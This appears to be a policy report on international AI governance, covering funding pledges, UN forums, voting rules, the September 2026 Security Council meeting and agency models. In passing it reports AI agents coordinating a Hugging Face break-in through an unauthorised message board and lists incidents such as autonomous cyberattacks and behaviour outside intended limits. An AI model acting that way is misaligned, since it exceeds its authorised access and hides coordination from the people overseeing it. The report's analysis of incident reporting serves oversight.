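| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Work on AI's effects on people and society |
| Capital investment by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2025 | Roughly $400 billion | Mostly data centres and chips |

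The first six add up to about $1.3 billion, most of it spread over several years, while the four companies invested that much in a little over a day.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is an exception. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. But its wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, so it has more to give when OpenAI does well in the race.

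### Whether payment changes the model or only the application

A pledge of $84 million would probably change only an application built on an existing model, because adapting such a model is the cheapest way to win the money. The finalists in DARPA's challenge did this, with credit from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to use those companies' models. The teams produced useful tools, but the challenge did not require any change to the models themselves.

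Adapting a finished model has limits. Laukkonen and colleagues cite research finding that truthfulness and cultural knowledge largely take shape in the first stage of training, before developers teach a model how to behave. Later training can teach a model to be polite in Quechua, but it cannot easily make up for Quechua texts missing from the first stage. A fund that wants better base models could therefore pay for data that every developer may use. This costs far less than building a frontier model and does not require the laboratories to agree to anything.

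Large customers can ask laboratories for more expensive changes than prizes can. Suppose a safer base design would cost a laboratory $300 million a year, which is more than any prize in the table would cover. If a group of governments required that design and spent $2 billion a year on the laboratory's AI, and the laboratory kept 20% of that as profit, it would lose $400 million a year by failing to meet their terms. The offers of AI for $1 also suggest that companies value public customers highly.

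Governments have begun to use their purchasing power to influence AI, though not always for safety. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and the US government decides what counts as neutral. Another country could define neutrality differently, and a developer might then build a separate version for each. Buyers have more influence over the base model if they all require the same thing, such as a low rate of invented answers on a shared test hidden from developers.

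Money could also change the order in which new abilities arrive. *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang, argues that this order matters as much as the abilities themselves and that the United States should speed up beneficial and defensive technologies. For example, a tool that repairs old software protects more people if it arrives before models that can attack that software. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that published the essay, reports that one proposal's author has won grants to explore a non-profit that would remove a common type of flaw from open-source code. Such projects do not require anyone to slow down, but they also do not restrict what laboratories build in the meantime.

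### Whether payment slows the race or feeds it

The effect on the race depends largely on what the funder rewards. A prize for the first developer to reach a goal rewards speed, and in Gan's model, competition for a prize that depends on speed was a major cause of danger. A fund that pays for every product that passes gives developers less reason to hurry. The vaccine fund reserved some money for later entrants, which helped attract the Serum Institute. Kremer and colleagues warn that when the goal is distant, reserving money this way may deter the first inventor, who can expect a smaller reward.

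The choice of goal also affects whether a pledge encourages companies to build more capable AI. A pledge for a health assistant that can be built on last year's open-weight model gives nobody a reason to train a stronger one, while a pledge for an AI scientist that can make discoveries on its own would pay for the capability that many people want to slow down. Companies will lobby for goals that suit them. Kremer and colleagues observe that firms with a product close to market have the strongest reason to influence the choice, and that politicians prefer quick successes. In AI, the firms closest to market would often be the leading laboratories.

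A fund could refuse to pay developers that break an agreed limit on the pace of development. This might influence a company for which $84 million is a large sum, but a laboratory that expects to earn billions from being first would readily give it up. Access to public-sector customers in many countries would be a stronger incentive.

Some goals are limited by something other than the quality of AI models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process. He expects AI to produce many more candidates and fears that they will overwhelm the regulators. His company would gain from faster approval of drugs discovered with its models, but the delay is real. Governments that want medicines sooner could pay for clinical trials and more regulatory staff, which would save lives without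 giving any AI laboratory a reason to speed up development.

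## Forums, membership and voting

Before states can buy an AI system together, inspect each other's data centres or recognise each other's certificates, they have to agree on who decides and how. In 2026 governments discussed AI in at least seven international forums. Only the UN Security Council could impose a rule on every country, and either the United States or China can veto its decisions.

### Few members or many

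Smaller groups reach agreement faster, partly because fewer members can object. Suppose each member independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a proposal, and one objection blocks it. A group of seven would agree 70% of the time, a group of 21 about 34% of the time, and all 193 UN members about once in 20,000 attempts. In practice, diplomats rewrite a text until no one objects, so large groups can still agree, but often on vague texts.

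A small group of countries can achieve a lot if its members control most of the resources they want to regulate. For example, a limit on training runs that the United States and China both kept would cover most of the world's AI compute. However, other countries could undermine the limit by hosting data centres for companies that wanted to avoid it. They would have little reason to refuse that business if nobody had consulted them.

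The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons began as identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then won stronger promises on access to civilian nuclear technology and on disarmament. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Nearly every country later joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three built nuclear weapons.

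### One proposal in three bodies

Suppose a government proposes that every state must make its frontier developers report serious incidents to a new international office within 72 hours. The deadline comes from GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from a security policy centre in Geneva. The government could take the proposal to three bodies:

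- The G20 has 21 members (19 countries, the European Union and the African Union) and works by consensus.
- The Security Council has 15 members. A decision takes nine votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it.
- The General Assembly gives each of the UN's 193 members one vote. Budget decisions take two-thirds of the votes cast, and the office would need a budget.

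The table shows what would happen in two cases. In the first, only the United States objects. In the second, the major powers agree, but 70 developing countries object because the plan offers them no money. The 70 include India and four members of the Security Council.

| | G20 | Security Council | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the United States objects | Fails | Fails by veto, 14 to 1 | Passes, 192 to 1 |
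| 70 developing countries object | Fails | Passes, 11 to 4 | Fails, 123 to 70 |
| What approval would create | A political promise | A duty for all UN members, if the Council makes it binding | An office with a budget, but no duty to report to it |

The Assembly could open the office despite American objections, but most of the companies with something to report are American, and the United States would not have to make them report it. In the Council, the United States could let the proposal pass by abstaining, because only a vote against it counts as a veto.

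The wording of a rule also determines which side needs the votes. Under a 2015 Security Council resolution, UN sanctions on Iran would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. When European governments complained in 2025, Russia and China needed nine votes to keep the sanctions lifted and got four. They could not use their vetoes to block the sanctions, because restoring them required no vote.

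Votes can also depend on what each member contributes, as they did in Intelsat. If votes matched shares of AI compute, the United States would have 72%, China 10% and everyone else 18%. Raising the threshold for a decision to 85% would stop the United States from deciding alone, but China still could not block a decision alone, because the United States and everyone else would together have 90%. China would have a veto only if the threshold were above 90%, and then many smaller groups of countries could block decisions too.

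The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer uses a double majority. Members can tighten an existing limit by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The new limit then binds every member, including those that voted against it. An AI agreement could adjust a compute threshold this way, without a new treaty each time. GCSP suggests a threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, with regular reviews as training methods improve.

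### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created one body to assess the evidence on AI and another to discuss policy. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Under a consensus rule, the United States alone could have blocked the appointments.

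The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. According to Tanner and colleagues, they made no policy recommendations when they presented the panel's first report in July, because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The panel also publishes shorter briefs between its annual reports. A September brief described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated the Hugging Face break-in through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

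The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all UN members and to companies, researchers and campaign groups. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* describes the Dialogue's purpose as discussing cooperation and sharing lessons, so it does not negotiate treaties. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and sources differ on attendance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives 163 national delegations and more than 3,000 participants, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

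The session's main output was a non-binding 18-page summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They found broad support for protecting children and human rights, and for helping developing countries to build and govern AI as well as use it. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that letting everyone take part makes the Dialogue legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum that all participants will accept.

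At the session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI, a network for building skills, a child safety pledge and an initiative on environmental transparency. In its statement to the meeting, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress. Guterres is stepping down, so his successor will have to find the money. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026), Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues consider continuing this work a key task for the next Secretary-General.

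The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Tanner and colleagues report that the Assembly has so far authorised no sessions after this one, while the scientific panel has a three-year mandate.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

France held the Council's presidency in September and called a meeting on AI and international security for the 23rd. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Four outside speakers made proposals, most of which appear in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026):

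- Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and licences for frontier AI. He rejected the companies' argument that a race forces them to hurry, and told the Council that they could slow down if they chose.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities.
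- Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests, verification and a system for notifying states of serious incidents.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share complete records of what their agents did in an incident. He also warned that powerful AI could become concentrated in a few companies and countries.

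All four wanted better incident reporting, which makes it the most promising subject for a first agreement. The governments were further apart. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, summarises their statements. The French foreign minister wanted states to write rules within the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls, and international talks to be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Russia's conditions would give every state a veto and leave the companies without a formal role.

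### What Washington and Beijing want from the UN

The US government has consistently opposed global governance of AI. Kratsios told the AI summit in New Delhi in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In June a State Department official instead offered other countries "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to new technology through partnerships between market economies (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces this policy to a belief that international bodies favour burdensome rules and are increasingly open to Chinese influence. The administration would rather set standards by getting other countries to use American technology.

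China favours shared governance under the UN, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight there. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) presents this diplomacy as a threat to the American lead. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the United States as the outlier, because even Xi Jinping sounds more open to ground rules than Trump.

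Voting rules explain part of this difference. The United States has one of 193 votes in the General Assembly, while the main group of developing countries, which often acts with China, has more than two-thirds. Both powers have a veto in the Security Council. China therefore gives up little by supporting a UN process without binding powers, and such a process can isolate the United States. China's support for oversight would be more credible if it offered to admit foreign inspectors, which neither government has done. The Trump administration will discuss AI with China directly, so it objects to global bodies rather than to all agreements.

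### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China is also creating an organisation outside the UN. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI develops in a beneficial, safe and equitable way. Guterres attended the signing.

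The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Experts at a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the organisation had few African members and was more about appearances than commitments. The first criticism is hard to reconcile with 10 of the 29 signatories being African. The second is fair so far, since China Daily's account of the agreement mentions no tests, inspections or limits.

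A state usually has to ratify a founding treaty, not just sign it, to become a member, and the treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it. Neither news report gives the number of ratifications needed or the voting rules. China can set up an international organisation quickly. A mediation organisation it founded in Hong Kong opened in October 2025, less than five months after 33 countries signed its convention.

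The voting rules will show how much control China wants. China has about 26% of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it also founded, and can block the bank's most important decisions alone because they need 75%. If the new organisation gave each country one vote, the 28 other founders could outvote China.

### The summit series, the G7 and the G20

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 as a small meeting about frontier risks. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that 100 people attended Bletchley, more than 1,000 attended Paris in 2025 and 600,000 attended New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. The New Delhi declaration was voluntary and required little, which allowed it to win the support of nearly 90 countries and organisations. These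 included the United States, even though Kratsios had just rejected global governance at the summit.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), published in July by the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School, credits the summits with growing international participation. It also finds that informal governance, agendas set by each host and an improvised secretariat limit their long-term effect on policy. It recommends a permanent staff, coordination between hosts, and two tracks of participation with additional technical meetings, so that larger public events do not crowd out work on frontier AI. These changes would address a weakness of the series, since a new host can drop whatever the previous one started. However, a secretariat could remind governments of their promises but could not enforce them.

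The G7 countries can meet more easily and share more interests, but they also need American consent. At Evian in June 2026 they invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to join the discussions. Leaders agreed to work on common rules to protect children online, including AI that adapts its language to a child's age. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' statements did not mention the G7's own Hiroshima process.

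Consensus in the G20, where Britain hopes to agree its Manchester Compact, can depend on which members attend. The United States boycotted the November 2025 summit in South Africa, and the other leaders adopted a declaration without it. Trump then announced that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit in Florida. If a host can exclude members, it can influence the consensus in a way that no voting rule provides for.

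### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Two days before the Security Council meeting, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
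- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses an agreed capability threshold.

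The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, France, Japan and the United Kingdom are not on the list, which remains open to other leaders. Five of the 20 countries later signed the Paris Declaration in November.

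The demand for mandatory testing is weaker than it sounds, because the leaders address it to companies and do not promise laws to enforce it. Their idea for an institution is more original, because a threshold would oblige governments to meet as soon as a danger appeared, when the next summit might be months away.

Someone would have to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. If the members voted on this, a government could protect its own company by delaying the vote. The World Health Organization avoids this problem by letting its director-general declare a health emergency. The director-general did so for mpox in July 2022, although the expert committee could not agree. An AI institution could give the same power to its head or to a group of evaluators, and leave the response to the member states.

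### Nuclear and chemical models for an agency

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), point to earlier successes in managing global risks, including nuclear weapons and infectious disease. The OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have powers that the signatories of the Call left open.

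| | Institution in the Call | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Standards, verification and emergency meetings | Checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons | Checking that states destroy chemical weapons and do not make new ones |
| Inspectors | Not specified | Its own | Its own |
| Who decides | Not specified | A board of 35 states, mostly by simple majority | A council of 41 states, by two-thirds of all members on matters of substance |
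| Response to a violation | Not specified | Report to the Security Council | Suspend the state's rights, or refer the case to the UN |

The IAEA's board reserves some seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the OPCW's council reserves some for those with the largest chemical industries. A similar AI board could guarantee seats to the United States and China and let other members elect the rest.

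Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW lets a single state veto a finding. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against. The OPCW's rules for surprise inspections go further, because an inspection that one member requests of another goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it within 12 hours. But no member has ever requested one, perhaps because accusing another government is politically damaging. An AI institution could choose some sites at random, so that inspecting them wouldn't require one government to accuse another.

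*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines the powers, governance and breaches of several security agreements to draw lessons for AI. It emphasises verification, enforcement, the balance of power between members, incentives to take part, and ways to adapt to fast-changing technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model for adapting to new technology, because amending it requires the consent of a majority of its members, including all the recognised nuclear powers.

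Experts disagree about whether an agency could check AI at all. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by the law journal Just Security, argue that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. If they are right, the institution in the Call could oversee companies' work before release as well as the finished models. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, by contrast, argues that some obstacles to verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution, and that major powers have never clearly restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Its alternative is an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less intrusive monitoring but could erode national sovereignty.

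The two arguments partly concern different goals. Auditors can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised even if they cannot prove that a country has no secret project, so an agency that began by auditing known companies would have an easier task than one that had to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, sets the harder goal. Its parties would have to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop anyone from building superintelligence. This is a stronger duty than the nuclear treaty's promise not to help others get weapons.

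### Seats for parties that are not states

Companies can do things that governments cannot, such as change a model within days or provide records of how an agent behaved. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* observes that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. Yet existing arms-control bodies answer to states, and *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) points out that AI companies are not accountable to these bodies.

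A company can legitimately sign alongside governments, as in Paris, as a promise about its own conduct. Giving it a vote on rules for its competitors or the public would be much harder to justify. Altman seemed to accept this at the Security Council when he said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The chemical industry offers a workable precedent, since companies helped negotiators test inspection methods for the chemical weapons treaty but have no vote in the OPCW.

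Scientists can give rival governments a shared account of the facts. Their seats are legitimate if they are competent, disclose their interests and come from many countries, but expertise does not entitle them to decide how much risk a society should accept. The UN panel's co-chairs kept these roles separate in their July report. Bengio blurred them in September by calling for licences, which gives governments an excuse to dismiss panel findings they dislike.

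Workers know how employers use AI, and those at AI laboratories may be the first to see a danger. The International Labour Organization (ILO) has given workers votes since 1919. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, and all four vote independently. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so governments cannot adopt one on their own if every delegate votes. The workers' delegates get their legitimacy from the unions that choose them, though most of the world's workers do not belong to a union.

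Campaign groups can investigate harm and publicise broken promises, including those of their own governments. Attending a meeting may not give them much influence. Alanoca and Okolo report that organisers in New Delhi left civil society out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended. They worry that visas and the cost of a stay in Geneva will keep many groups away from the next summit. Campaign groups' participation is easier to defend if they disclose who funds them and if groups from poorer countries can afford to come.

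In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the world's population and be independent of laboratories and governments. If organisers drew 1,000 members by lot in proportion to population, about 350 would come from India and China and about 40 from the United States. The assembly could claim to represent the public better than any company or campaign group. But it would depend on governments to carry out its decisions, and the US government would have little reason to accept a body in which Americans had about 4% of the votes.

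### When forums overlap

Having several forums lets states turn to another when one is blocked. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The following June, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where Russia was a member but had no veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible.

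Willing states can also leave a stalled forum and make their own agreement. Talks on landmines under a UN weapons convention, which works by consensus, produced only weak limits in 1996. Canada then invited states that wanted a complete ban to sign one, and 122 did in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states announced that they would withdraw because they feared an attack by Russia. A coalition for AI safety that leaves out the strongest developers could lose members in the same way.

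Overlap also allows forum shopping, in which a state chooses the body with the weakest requirements. A government that does not want outside testing can join the Shanghai organisation and still claim to support AI governance. Joining a stricter forum as well would not prevent this, because states can belong to several at once. The United Arab Emirates, for example, signed both the American-led San Francisco Declaration and the Call for Control. Such states can carry ideas between rival groups, but they can also benefit from each without accepting serious obligations to any.

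In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global*, Oweke warns that the patchwork of standards can worsen harm across borders, and suggests a central mechanism to coordinate them. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil doubts that a single agency could handle the variety of problems AI poses, and favours updating existing UN bodies instead. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which one participant compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's. The UN could coordinate the other forums this way without taking them over, but only if the forums agree on some basic terms.

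A shared definition of a serious incident would be a good start. GCSP's list includes stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards and behaviour outside intended limits. The last category would cover the Medicare breach. New York and California have separate laws on reporting AI incidents, but Tanner and colleagues note that the two states have coordinated their definitions. If international forums did the same, a company could send one report to all of them, and a government could not escape the duty to report by choosing a forum with a narrower definition.
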